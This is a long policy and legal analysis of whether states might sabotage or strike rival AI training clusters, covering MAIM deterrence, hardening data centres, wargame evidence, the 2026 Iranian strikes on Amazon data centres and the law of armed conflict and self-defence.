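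Poor intelligence could also lead to war by mistake. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so anxiously that misunderstandings become likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead.

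The political scientist Sarah Kreps, whose chapter opens the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also sees danger in the ambiguous period before AGI, when governments may miscalculate. She argues that developing AGI faster could improve stability by shortening that period. Her argument works only if AGI's arrival makes the balance of power clearer and leaves no state at the mercy of another. If leaders expect the period to end in one state's permanent dominance, shortening it gives them less time to find an alternative to attacking.

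### The cost of an attack

In the example, a cost of 20 could represent a 10% chance of a general war that the attacker regards as twice as bad as being dominated (0.1 × 200). If the chance of war rises above 17.5%, the cost exceeds 35 and no open strike is worthwhile, even when the attacker is certain that the run will bring decisive advantage. The result depends heavily on a probability that no government can estimate well.

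Wildeford and Delaney think the risk of escalation could deter even a cyberattack on an AI project. They cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They expect a missile strike on a data centre to be riskier still. An attacker would also face the problem that governments regard training AI as normal and launching missiles at data centres as outrageous.

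Wildeford and Delaney count the difficulty of identifying an AI-assisted attacker among the weaknesses of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because deterrence requires each side to know whom to punish. The same difficulty makes sabotage more tempting, since a government that expects to escape blame risks less by attacking. Small covert attacks could therefore become common without deterring either side from racing.

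Past decisions about attacking nuclear programmes suggest that the danger to the attacker matters a great deal. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007, and the United States joined Israel in bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. In 1964, before China had tested a bomb, American officials considered attacking its nuclear sites but decided against it. The two countries with the most advanced AI both have nuclear weapons, so an attack by either on the other would be far more dangerous than these earlier cases.

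Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. Their counterexample is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. The parallel is only partial, because photographs showed weapons that were already there, and President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike, which gave the Soviet Union time to back down. A government worried about a training run could likewise begin with demands, sanctions or threats, and an attack would become likely mainly after these failed.

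Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China therefore sabotages the American project, and the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. The last claim does not follow from the others, because American leaders might believe that China would back down first.

Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could act on that belief by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, hardening them and concealing their progress. They call this strategy risky but not obviously riskier than a poorly coordinated MAIM regime. If China took the promise seriously, C would rise enough to rule out a strike, but if China thought it was a bluff, the two countries could end up in a war neither had expected.

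Other critics accept the goal of deterrence but not the regime's present design. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk of losing control of AI, examined what would have to change for the regime to meet the conditions for deterrence. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in September 2025, defending deterrence as the best available option. Their proposal requires leaders to think that a bid for dominance risks enough interference to make restraint the better choice, but it does not require every attack to succeed.

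The risk of an attack can deter a state from a training run, but only if the risk is large compared with the prize. A 10% chance of a month's delay will not deter a state that thinks AGI will let it dominate the world. Mazarr notes that the threat may also encourage a state to hurry, because a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks can then prevent the attack.

### Hardening the data centres or leaving them exposed

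If progress towards AGI depends on very large computing projects, Burdette and Demelash of RAND recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, the opposite of the MAIM paper's advice. Such sites would lower q, the chance that an attack works. Halving q from 0.3 to 0.15 raises the threshold for an open strike from 0.5 to 1, so the strike cannot be worthwhile.

Hendrycks and colleagues' case for MAIM depends on sabotage being relatively easy. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay concluded that states should preserve their mutual vulnerability as the technology changes. States might agree to keep their computing power concentrated and unprotected, and to disclose how much they have and what it is being used for.

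Mazarr thinks this misunderstands Cold War stability. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so neither gained by striking first. He argues that MAIM relies on the first strike itself to maintain stability. His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, begins with mutual promises not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign AI programmes closely, keep up in AI development and protect its society against AI-enabled attacks and accidents.

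*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) proposes a strategy similar in spirit. In nuclear planning, a force that can "ride out" an attack can absorb it and still respond, which removes the pressure to fire first. Frelinger and Mueller would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled military capabilities. Their priority is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI while keeping as many options as possible open for later leaders, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

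The two halves of the Rideout strategy restrain different countries. Stronger American data centres lower China's q in the formula, so China has less reason to attack. Better American defences against Chinese AI-enabled weapons lower L, the loss the United States would suffer if China got ahead, so the United States has less reason to attack China. If L falls from 100 to 50 and the other numbers stay the same, an open strike is no longer worthwhile even if p is 1.

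A country can adopt Frelinger and Mueller's approach alone, without trusting its rival. The main drawback is that protecting a training programme can look like preparation for dominance. A rival might also strike before the protection was finished, while q was still high. Mazarr proposes promises of restraint to reduce such fears, but concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

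Hardening has a more serious drawback for those who fear loss of control more than domination, because a government might need to stop a runaway foreign project and be unable to. MAIM's supporters can reasonably object that the Rideout strategy protects the dangerous project along with the harmless ones. The choice depends on whether a mistaken attack or an unstoppable project seems more dangerous, and RAND's finding that war is unlikely does not settle that.

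### How people behave in exercises

No state is known to have attacked a data centre to stop the development of an AI model it feared, so some of the evidence comes from games. *Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise in which teams representing governments and AI companies race to develop advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers reported that player governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. They said this concern had grown over time.

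RAND has run its own series of exercises, called Day After AGI, to work out how the United States should prepare for and respond to advances in AI. A simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through a scenario that combines an acute crisis with a sign of where AI is heading. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a scenario called Two Moonshots.

Games are weak evidence of how often real governments would attack, because the designers choose the crises and the players know nobody will die. The *Intelligence Rising* result also differs from Burdette and Demelash's finding that a state protecting its monopoly is more likely to attack than one that is behind.

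### How much depends on beliefs

The features of a data centre affect several parts of the calculation. If a company concentrates its computing on one exposed site, q is higher, and if the site is far from a city, a strike may kill fewer people and have milder consequences for the attacker. Defence workloads on the site add to B. But p and L depend on what leaders think an advanced model could do and how they think its owner would use it. For the same data centre, none of the options in the table is worthwhile if leaders think the chance of a decisive advantage is 2%. At 30%, theft and covert sabotage are worthwhile, and at 70% an open strike is too.

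Formal models of the race also start from assumptions about what states believe. In a prisoner's-dilemma model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon for RAND, each state weighs the perceived benefits of reaching AGI first against the perceived risks of hurrying. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the contest between the United States and China as a series of strategic interactions. Researchers can use such models to work out what follows from a set of beliefs, but not to find out which beliefs a particular government holds.

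The available evidence suggests that neither government now believes it is approaching a decisive moment. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. He says most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. IAPS adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that enlarging today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction.

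These beliefs could change quickly. Mazarr wrote before later advances in AI cyber skill, and a clear case of AI systems rapidly improving their successors would be harder to dismiss. Political rhetoric could also change them. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which a Chinese official might read as a statement of what the United States would do with a lead.

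*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a government with good reason to race towards superintelligence should expect a rival to attack. The government might race because it expects a decisive military advantage and thinks states put their survival first. On the same assumptions, its rival has a strong reason to stop it, by force if necessary. If the government thinks an attack unlikely because the advantage would be modest, it has much less reason to race.

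Clark points out that Burdette and Demelash's findings create a dilemma for people who advise governments. Telling leaders that AI may transform the balance of power could make them more willing to attack, but not telling them could leave them unprepared. Rendall and colleagues see a similar trade-off, since leaders who dismiss superintelligence are less likely to start a preventive war but may also neglect the risk of losing control of it. Advisers could reduce the tension by explaining both the power of the technology and the limits of an attack, because a leader who takes AGI seriously may still decide against a strike that would only delay it.

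## When a training cluster may lawfully be attacked in war

Two separate bodies of law apply to a government's decision to strike a training cluster. The law on the use of force determines whether it may attack another state at all. The law of armed conflict determines what its forces may attack once fighting has begun. This second body of law binds the aggressor and the victim equally, so even a state defending itself can commit war crimes.

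The law of armed conflict applies only during an armed conflict. An armed conflict between states begins as soon as one engages in hostilities with the other. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by the lawyers Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, gives a recent example: Iran started armed conflicts with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain by bombing places there that were not American bases. A rival state that bombed a foreign training cluster in peacetime would also start an armed conflict, and its attack would have to satisfy both the law of armed conflict and the law on when states may use force. Stealing the weights would not normally start an armed conflict. Lawyers disagree about whether malware that causes little physical damage would.

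### The two conditions

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either condition is civilian and must not be the target of an attack, even if it seems dangerous, because the law has no intermediate status.

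The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, but lawyers generally regard this definition as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. *Military objectives*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, cites a 2016 speech in which the US State Department's legal adviser listed the definition among the customary rules.

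A commercial cluster is unlikely to qualify as a lawful target by its nature. The Government of Canada's *Chapter 4*, part of a military manual, limits that category to things that are fundamentally military, such as weapons and bases. Location could matter more. In the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at the US Military Academy, write that a data centre's buildings are unlikely to qualify by location unless the site already has military significance, as a base does. A company that accepts the American government's offer of land on an air base might therefore give an attacker an argument that would not apply to the same building in a business park. Elsewhere, the case for attacking a cluster depends on its use, meaning what it does now, or its purpose, meaning what it will do later.

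Lawyers disagree about how closely an object must be connected with the fighting before it may be attacked. The *Law of War Manual* of the US Department of Defense does not require the object's contribution to be direct or proximate. A study group of the International Law Association, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, requires "a proximate nexus between the object and the fighting". According to Just Security, the threshold for an effective contribution is fairly low in practice, and the requirement of a definite advantage excludes more targets.

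The 1987 commentary on the Protocol by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) rules out attacks that offer only "potential or indeterminate advantages". The American manual also excludes hypothetical or speculative advantages, but it does not require the advantage to be immediate. This matters for a training run because an attack would deny the enemy a model that would have arrived weeks or months later.

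Backups complicate the question, because a strike may cause only a month's delay if the developer has a current checkpoint and a spare cluster elsewhere. The Lieber Institute article allows that destroying a server might offer no definite advantage when the same information is stored in several places, and that even a very valuable computer may not qualify as a military objective if the enemy has several alternatives. Just Security holds that striking one of several data storage sites still offers a definite advantage, but a small one, which makes civilian losses harder to justify. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, holds that lawyers should ignore backups when assessing the advantage. An off-site checkpoint could therefore help to protect the cluster legally on the Lieber Institute's approach, but would not affect its status on UNIDIR's.

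### What an attacker has to know

An attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target before striking it. In case of doubt, the Protocol presumes that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The United States long denied that customary law contained such a presumption. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, Voss (2023) explains that the Department of Defense added one to its manual in July 2023, though in a way she expects to cause confusion. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* welcomes a related change clarifying that a commander must decide in good faith that a target is a military objective before attacking it.

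The Protocol's presumption concerns whether such an object "is being used" to contribute to military action, so its words fit doubt about present use better than doubt about future use. But *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu 2026), a paper for the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, applies the presumption to both. On its reading, an attacker who lacks enough information to conclude that a facility is contributing to military action, or that someone intends it to, must treat the facility as civilian. The American manual's presumption is also broad enough to cover both.

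Some doubt is permissible, because commanders in war are rarely certain. Just Security describes a sliding scale, on which the acceptable amount of doubt depends on the value of the target, the likelihood of success and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. Better intelligence can normally reduce the doubt, but only up to a point for an unfinished frontier model, because even the developer does not know exactly what the model will be able to do until it is trained and tested.

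### Three readings of "purpose"

Sari and Evans observe that states deliberately wrote many rules of armed conflict in general terms to fit very different situations, and that some disagreements about their meaning are old and unresolved. The purpose test, for example, is read in at least three ways.

On the strictest reading, expected future military use makes an object a lawful target only if that use is close to certain. Just Security applies this standard to the Amazon data centres and concludes that the strikes on them were unlawful if the enemy was not using the buildings for military purposes and would not "almost certainly" do so later.

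The ICRC's commentary defines purpose as an object's intended future use. *Purposes and Basic Principles of the Law of War*, a US Army course text, repeats this definition and gives the example of civilian buses on their way to the front to carry soldiers. Under this reading, the attacker needs evidence of a plan. Opinio Juris suggests that, for a data centre, such evidence might be an explicit contract to host military AI or offensive cyber capabilities in the future.

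The American manual reads "purpose" most widely, defining it to include an object's possible future use as well as its intended use. It gives the example of a civilian airport whose runways could qualify as a military objective because an air force might need them immediately if its own became unusable.

Suppose a defence ministry has a written plan to take over a company's cluster if its own computers fail, which they probably won't. The ministry intends to use the cluster, but only conditionally, and that use is far from certain, so the cluster might qualify as a target on the ICRC's reading but not on Just Security's. If the ministry has no plan but could easily take the cluster over, the cluster could be a target only on the American reading.

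Alcala and Nasu take the possible-use reading furthest. In their view, data centres may be legitimate targets even when no armed force is using them. Military ownership of the equipment, or a contract for its military use, can be enough evidence of the enemy's intent. Privately owned servers might also qualify because of their specific capabilities, and very powerful computers because they could provide alternative computing for battlefield simulations. Alcala and Nasu say states have long treated some civilian infrastructure, including oil refineries, as a legitimate target because of its design or latent military potential.

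Their article is not official American policy, and they limit their argument. Identifying an object's military potential creates no presumption that it is a target. The attacker still has to show an effective contribution and a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. The refinery comparison is also weaker for training than for other kinds of computing. A refinery's fuel can go into a tank the same day, and a powerful computer can start a military simulation as soon as someone loads the software, but an unfinished model cannot do the work that a rival fears.

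### Why the claim needs the widest reading

The argument that a leading cluster is a military asset, whatever building or company houses it, rests on the premise that a model "may" bring a large advantage. That possibility is not enough to satisfy the near-certain reading. In the earlier illustration, a training run had about a 6% chance of leading to a decisive advantage, so an attacker who believed that figure would be nearly certain that the run would not produce one.

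The intended-use reading is also hard to satisfy when the developer's plans are civilian. An attacker could point to the government's intentions instead, which may count for more in wartime because governments can often requisition private equipment. But the attacker would need evidence about that particular government and cluster. A model's expected capability might make a plan to use it more likely, but it does not show that anyone has one.

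Only the possible-use reading remains, and even that may not cover training runs. The American example of the runway concerns an existing object that the enemy could use immediately. A training run's product does not exist yet, may disappoint, and would still need an owner willing to use it for war. The claim about training runs therefore has to stretch "possible" to cover a chain of uncertain events. It must also show a definite advantage, which cannot be speculative under the American manual.

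It is also somewhat unclear whether the future use that matters is the cluster's or the model's. The Army course text helps a little, because it lists a factory producing ball bearings for the armed forces as an objective by purpose, even though only the factory's products go near the front. By analogy, an attacker could treat a cluster as a factory for a model that armed forces are going to use. The analogy works best when the armed forces have ordered the product. It gives little guidance on a factory that makes ball bearings for bicycles and might one day receive an army order.

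### Objects that sustain a war

The United States also takes a wider view than most states of what counts as military action. An American statute on military commissions refers to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability", and the Department of Defense relies on similar language. On this view, an enemy's main source of income can be a target because the income pays for the war. Supporters cite the Union's destruction of Confederate cotton in the American Civil War. From 2015, the United States applied the idea by bombing oil tankers and stores of cash belonging to the Islamic State group.

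Critics, including the ICRC and many scholars, object that almost everything in a modern economy helps to sustain a war. Farms feed the soldiers' families and car exports bring in taxes. If that is enough, the definition excludes very little. They accept that an oil refinery can be a target when it fuels military vehicles, but not merely because its owner pays tax. American doctrine has a separate rule for people. *FM 6-27*, the 2019 US Army and Marine Corps handbook on the law of land warfare, states that civilians who buy war bonds or work in a munitions factory far from the battlefield are not taking a direct part in hostilities, so an enemy may not target them for doing so.

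The war-sustaining position gives only limited support to the claim about training runs. It widens the kind of contribution that counts, from fighting to paying for the fighting, but does not obviously change how likely a future contribution has to be. A cluster that earned a large share of an enemy's export income by serving foreign customers might qualify in the same way as an oil field, because of its current income. A cluster devoted to training an unreleased model earns nothing until the company sells access to the model.

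A state that adopts these wide readings also gives its opponents an argument for attacking its own clusters. For example, if American lawyers treat possible future use and economic support as enough to make a cluster a lawful target, a government at war with the United States can cite them when it chooses which American clusters to attack.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

The first real test of these rules on commercial data centres came in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. On 1 March, Iranian Shahed 136 drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, perhaps by a nearby strike that was not aimed at it. The strikes caused fires and power cuts, and firefighters' water did further damage. Banking and food-delivery apps stopped working in the UAE, and Amazon told customers to copy their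 data to other regions. Services in the UAE were still disrupted eleven days later.

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had launched the attacks "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, according to Just Security. The Intercept reports that the aim was to highlight that role. The difference matters because an attacker has to establish what a building does before striking it, so a strike made to find out would break the rules even if the building turned out to be military.

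Nobody has published evidence showing whether any armed force used these buildings. Amazon is one of four companies that provide cloud computing to the US Department of Defense under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract. But American rules generally require contractors to keep the department's data in the United States or on department premises unless an official authorises another location. According to Just Security, the department would hesitate to store classified data in a commercial building in the Gulf. Running AI models there is more plausible, because armed forces want computing close to the fighting to reduce delay. Other states in the war might also have used the sites.

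Legal analysts who started from these facts reached different conclusions:

| Analysis | View of the strikes |
|---|---|
| Just Security | Unlawful if there was no military use and none was almost certain to follow; otherwise impossible to judge from public information |
| Opinio Juris | Probably war crimes, since nothing indicated present or planned military AI |
| UNIDIR | No public evidence that the sites contributed to operations; a site with both civilian and military users may become a lawful target |
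| Buzatu | The public record does not establish that the strikes were lawful |

Much of the difference between Opinio Juris and Just Security concerns what to infer from the lack of any sign of military use. Opinio Juris treats it as a strong reason to think the sites were civilian, while Just Security leaves open the possibility that Iran knew something it did not publish. Just Security's caution seems better as a judgment about what Iran's commanders knew, but Iran's own explanation counts against them, and the presumption of civilian status required them to have evidence of military use before launching the drones.

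Iran's later list of "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", apparently based on company ties, is harder to defend. Just Security states that the test is whether the particular object serves the armed forces, or is certain to, not whether Amazon has a contract with an armed force. Microsoft reserves two groups of data centres, in Iowa and northern Virginia, exclusively for the Department of Defense. Those sites are much more exposed to lawful attack in a war with the United States than an ordinary Microsoft data centre in the Gulf.

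On 5 March American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran, according to Opinio Juris, which found too little information to classify those strikes. The same rules apply to Iran's strikes, and the lack of information about what happens inside a data centre supports neither side's account.

A cloud provider may spread a customer's work across several countries, some of which may be neutral. UNIDIR warns that a state trying to cut off an enemy's computing might feel driven to strike far from the fighting. A cluster in a neutral country would not become a lawful target just by meeting the definition of a military objective.

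The debate about the strikes was almost entirely about current use of cloud computing, so it is of little help in judging a training run's future product. An attacker also faces a different intelligence problem in each case. Buzatu explains that cloud software moves jobs between buildings and hides them from outsiders, which makes it hard to know where a military job is running. A frontier training run is so large that an attacker can narrow the possible sites to a few, but the attacker cannot see from outside who will use the result.

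### One cluster in five situations

Suppose two states are at war and one of them contains a company's leading cluster. The cluster's legal status can change depending on what it is doing and for whom, even if the building stays the same. The results below assume the other side has good information.

| Situation | Near-certain future use | Intended future use | Possible future use |
|---|---|---|---|
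| Commercial run, no military customer | Civilian | Civilian | Arguable, but the advantage is probably too speculative |
| Commercial run by a defence contractor | Civilian, unless the armed forces are committed to using this model | Depends on what the contract covers | Probably a military objective |
| Run ordered by a defence ministry | Military objective if the model will serve operations in this war | Military objective on the same condition | Military objective |
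| Finished run, weights elsewhere | Civilian | Civilian, unless someone plans another military use | Arguable |
| Cluster serving a model to armed forces | Military objective through present use | Military objective through present use | Military objective through present use |

**A commercial run with no military customer.** The company is training a model for offices and programmers, and the government has made no arrangement to use it. An attacker relying on possible use could point out that the same chips could start military work tomorrow. But that is true of most large data centres, and the Lieber Institute's exception for computers with several alternatives would protect many of them. The exception protects the largest cluster least, because the enemy has fewer substitutes for it. This is the best legal argument for treating the leading cluster differently from the rest, but it concerns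 the cluster's current computing power, so it would apply equally if the company were using the machines to forecast the weather.

**A commercial run by a defence contractor.** Investors are paying for the run, and the company also supplies finished models to the defence ministry. The supply contract is strong evidence of intended use if it provides for military use of the cluster itself, but it provides little evidence about this run if it covers only copies of earlier models running on the ministry's own computers.

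The result could change if the armed forces were already committed to adopting each new model soon after release. The US Department of Defense aims to do this within 30 days. During a war, such a commitment could make military use of the next model nearly certain, and the cluster would begin to resemble the ball-bearing factory. An attacker would still have to identify what the new model would add to military action beyond what the old one already provides. A model expected to find flaws in the attacker's air-defence software could add a great deal, while a slightly better writing assistant for staff officers would add very little.

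When a defence ministry orders a training run, the order supplies the evidence of purpose that the commercial cases lack. An attack may still be unlawful because of its timing. If training will take 90 days, and adapting and authorising the model another six months, an attacker who expects the war to end within weeks would gain no definite advantage by stopping the run. The model's intended use also matters. Just Security gives the example of a data centre that makes no effective contribution to military action because it only stores personnel records for civilian government workers with no military role. A ministry's order for a model to sort such records would not make the cluster a lawful target.

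In some cases, a cluster has finished training a model and the armed forces are running copies of it elsewhere. Just Security states that past training of a model now in military use does not by itself make the training site a target, and Ioannis Kalpouzos took the same view of the Indiana cluster. Destroying the cluster would not take the model away from anyone. The sites that now run the copies may be military objectives instead.

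A harder question is whether an attacker may strike the empty cluster because the enemy might train another model there. Lawyers had a similar argument about a Gaza tower that Israel destroyed in May 2021, after the people inside had been warned and had left. Israel said that Hamas had used offices there. The legal scholar Adil Haque argued that the tower did not qualify as a military objective by purpose, partly because Israel would presumably be watching it. Just Security's *The IDF Attack on al Jalaa Tower* disagreed, comparing the tower to an abandoned military facility to which Hamas might return for its equipment or to resume work.

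That reply is persuasive for a building that only an armed group had used and that the group left during a retreat. It is less persuasive for a commercial cluster, whose next job would ordinarily be civilian. If the chance of another military run were enough, a company's cluster would remain a lawful target indefinitely after training one model for its government.

**A cluster serving a model to armed forces.** Once military staff use the cluster to choose targets or plan operations, its present use meets the first condition, and the dispute about purpose no longer matters. Under the prevailing view, military use of part of a data centre makes the whole building a military objective if that part cannot be attacked separately. The cluster also meets the first condition when engineers use it to keep improving a model already in operations, in which case a training run is itself the military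 use.

A cluster could pass through several of these situations within a few days, because its operators can switch jobs by changing software. An attacker who has confirmed military use cannot assume that it continues a few days later. The rules on precautions require an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military objective.

### Weighing civilian losses at a shared site

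Even if the cluster qualifies as a military objective, the proportionality rule forbids attacking it if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military gain the attacker anticipates. Lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian part of a dual-use object counts in that comparison.

The United States and Israel treat an indivisible object that qualifies as a military objective as entirely military, so they do not count damage to its civilian parts as civilian harm when weighing an attack's harm against its military advantage. The ICRC, with wide support, does count it. Suppose a site uses 25,000 of its 500,000 chips to serve a targeting model to an air force and the rest to train a commercial model. If a missile strike would wreck the whole site, the ICRC would count the loss of the 475,000 commercial chips as civilian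 harm, and the United States and Israel would not. Both sides would count harm to people inside and to neighbouring homes.

Indirect effects matter on either approach if they lead to death, injury or physical damage. A commercial cloud may support hospitals or the software that runs desalination plants. If the attacker could foresee that patients would die because a hospital lost its records, those deaths count. Losing access to a bank account for a day does not count unless it leads to something worse, such as hunger. The law is unsettled on whether the loss of a digital service counts when it has no physical effects. The attacker may know little about these effects because companies do not publish which services run in which building.

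Proportionality might protect a cluster used only for training less than an ordinary cloud data centre, because few civilians depend on the cluster from day to day. A missile strike at night on a site far from a city might kill few people and interrupt no hospital. Building large data centres away from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, would also weaken this protection, since fewer expected deaths make an attack easier to justify once the site is a military objective. A remote location does not make a civilian cluster a military objective, though.

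A distant military gain also counts for little in the comparison. According to the ICRC's commentary, a "concrete and direct" advantage is one that is substantial and relatively close, and an advantage that would appear only in the long term should be disregarded. If an attacker bombed a cluster because its next model might shift the balance of power in two years, that benefit would therefore count for little. Stopping a military service already running on the cluster would count for more.

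An attacker must also choose feasible means that reduce civilian harm. Just Security suggests a cyber operation that cuts off military access, or a strike on only the part of a site that holds military servers. Opinio Juris doubts that physical weapons can be precise enough unless the owner has housed those servers separately, and warns that attacks on mixed data centres may be indiscriminate. On the ICRC's approach, destroying the whole site can be unlawful if a narrower attack is possible. A state can reduce the problem by keeping military work in separate buildings, which the law requires where feasible.

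The people who work at the site normally remain civilians. UNIDIR asks whether engineers at a data centre used by armed forces could lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. By the standard in *FM 6-27*, engineers who train a model far from the fighting are closer to munitions workers, whom an enemy may not target for doing that work. An engineer who helped to carry out a live cyberattack with the model would be much more likely to lose that protection. Even if the building were a lawful target, the attacker would have to count the deaths of the ordinary engineers as civilian harm.

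### The raids on Vemork and Peenemünde

States have attacked research and production sites to stop weapons that did not yet exist. The Vemork plant in Norway, owned by Norsk Hydro, made hydrogen for fertiliser and also produced heavy water, which German scientists wanted for nuclear reactor experiments. After occupying Norway in 1940, Germany demanded much more heavy water. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain got into the plant and blew up the heavy-water equipment without killing anyone. Production resumed within months. American bombers attacked in November, killing about 20 Norwegian civilians, and the Germans decided to move the remaining stock to Germany. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 18 people.

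The German army developed the V-2 ballistic missile at its research centre in Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. On the night of 17 August 1943 Britain sent nearly 600 bombers against it, with orders to hit the scientists' and engineers' housing as well as the workshops. The raid killed more than 700 people, most of them foreign labourers in a nearby camp. Historians often say it delayed the missile by about two months, though estimates vary. Germany moved production into tunnels, and the first V-2s hit Paris and London in September 1944.

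No binding treaty defined a military objective when the Allies attacked Peenemünde and Vemork in the Second World War. According to *Birth and Life of the Definition of Military Objectives*, reformers first achieved a definition in a 1969 resolution. Under the modern test, Peenemünde would qualify as a military objective by its nature, since it was an army weapons establishment. Vemork was a civilian company's plant, but an occupying power at war had demanded its heavy water for a state nuclear programme, so the Allies had evidence of intended use. Both sites resemble a cluster that a defence ministry has ordered to train a model, but neither is a precedent for attacking a company that makes a product for civilian customers on the grounds that its government might later want the product.

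The definite military advantage of attacking Vemork is less certain than the plant's purpose. German scientists were much further from a bomb than the Allies feared, so in hindsight the raids prevented little. But the law judges commanders by the information reasonably available when they decide, and in 1943 the Allies had serious grounds for concern. A state attacking a training cluster could make a similar argument about its intelligence, but it would need evidence comparable to the German demand for heavy water. It would also need evidence that the attack would do more than force the developer to resume training from a checkpoint at another site.

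The choice of means also matters. At Vemork, commandos destroyed the specific equipment and killed nobody, while bombers killed about 20 civilians at the same plant. An attacker with a workable way to disable one hall of a modern cluster would have to compare that option with bombing the whole site. The raid on Peenemünde is open to a different objection, because it targeted civilian scientists asleep in their homes. The ICRC lists those whom a party may directly target as combatants, fighters and civilians who are directly participating in hostilities, and the scientists were none of these. A state that bombed the houses of an AI developer's engineers today would be attacking civilians, even if the cluster where they worked was a military objective.

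## Whether building a powerful model can justify force in peacetime

The forces that attacked Vemork and Peenemünde belonged to states already at war with Germany. A government that wants to stop a foreign training run by force in peacetime needs a legal ground for using force at all, and the definition of a military objective does not provide one.

### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. The main exceptions are force authorised by the UN Security Council and self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". A state that defends itself must also show that its use of force was necessary, meaning that peaceful measures had failed or could not work, and proportionate, meaning that it used no more force than it needed to stop the attack. This rule is separate from the wartime rule of the same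 name, which compares civilian losses with military gain.

The Security Council can act earlier than a single state can, because it may authorise force against a threat to international peace before anyone has attacked. In 2004 it declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to be such a threat, and in principle it could take the same view of a training run. But the United States and China are permanent members and can veto any resolution against themselves.

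The ban on threats is a problem for MAIM, which relies on threats of sabotage. Just Security's *Are U.S. Threats or Use of Force Against Iran Lawful?* (2026), by Schmitt, Tess Bridgeman and Ryan Goodman, explains that a threat breaks the Charter if a state communicates it to another, it is credible and coercive, and carrying it out would have no legal basis. A government could therefore act unlawfully by threatening to bomb a rival's cluster, even if it never carried out the threat. If the threat left the rival no real choice but to sign a treaty limiting its training, the treaty could be void. An ally that knowingly lent its air bases for an unlawful strike would share responsibility for it.

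### How early self-defence can begin

Lawyers disagree about how long a state must wait before it defends itself. According to the news site Middle East Eye, the legal scholar Marko Milanovic distinguishes three positions: a state may act only after an attack has occurred, also against an imminent attack, or even against an expected future threat. A test that Schmitt proposed in 2003 falls between the second and third positions, allowing a state to act at the last moment when defence would still work.

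On the strictest position, a training run gives nobody a right to use force, because a company that adjusts a model's weights on its own premises has not attacked anyone, whatever the model might do later.

The second position goes back to 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote to the British that the need for self-defence must leave "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run of several weeks or months leaves time to deliberate and to choose among means. This is true even on the run's last day, because finishing a model is not the same as launching an attack with it.

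Schmitt restated his test in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). The opponent must be capable of attacking and irrevocably committed to doing so, and the defender must be about to lose its last chance to protect itself. He argues that the American government moved towards this view after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because terrorists or states with weapons of mass destruction might strike without warning.

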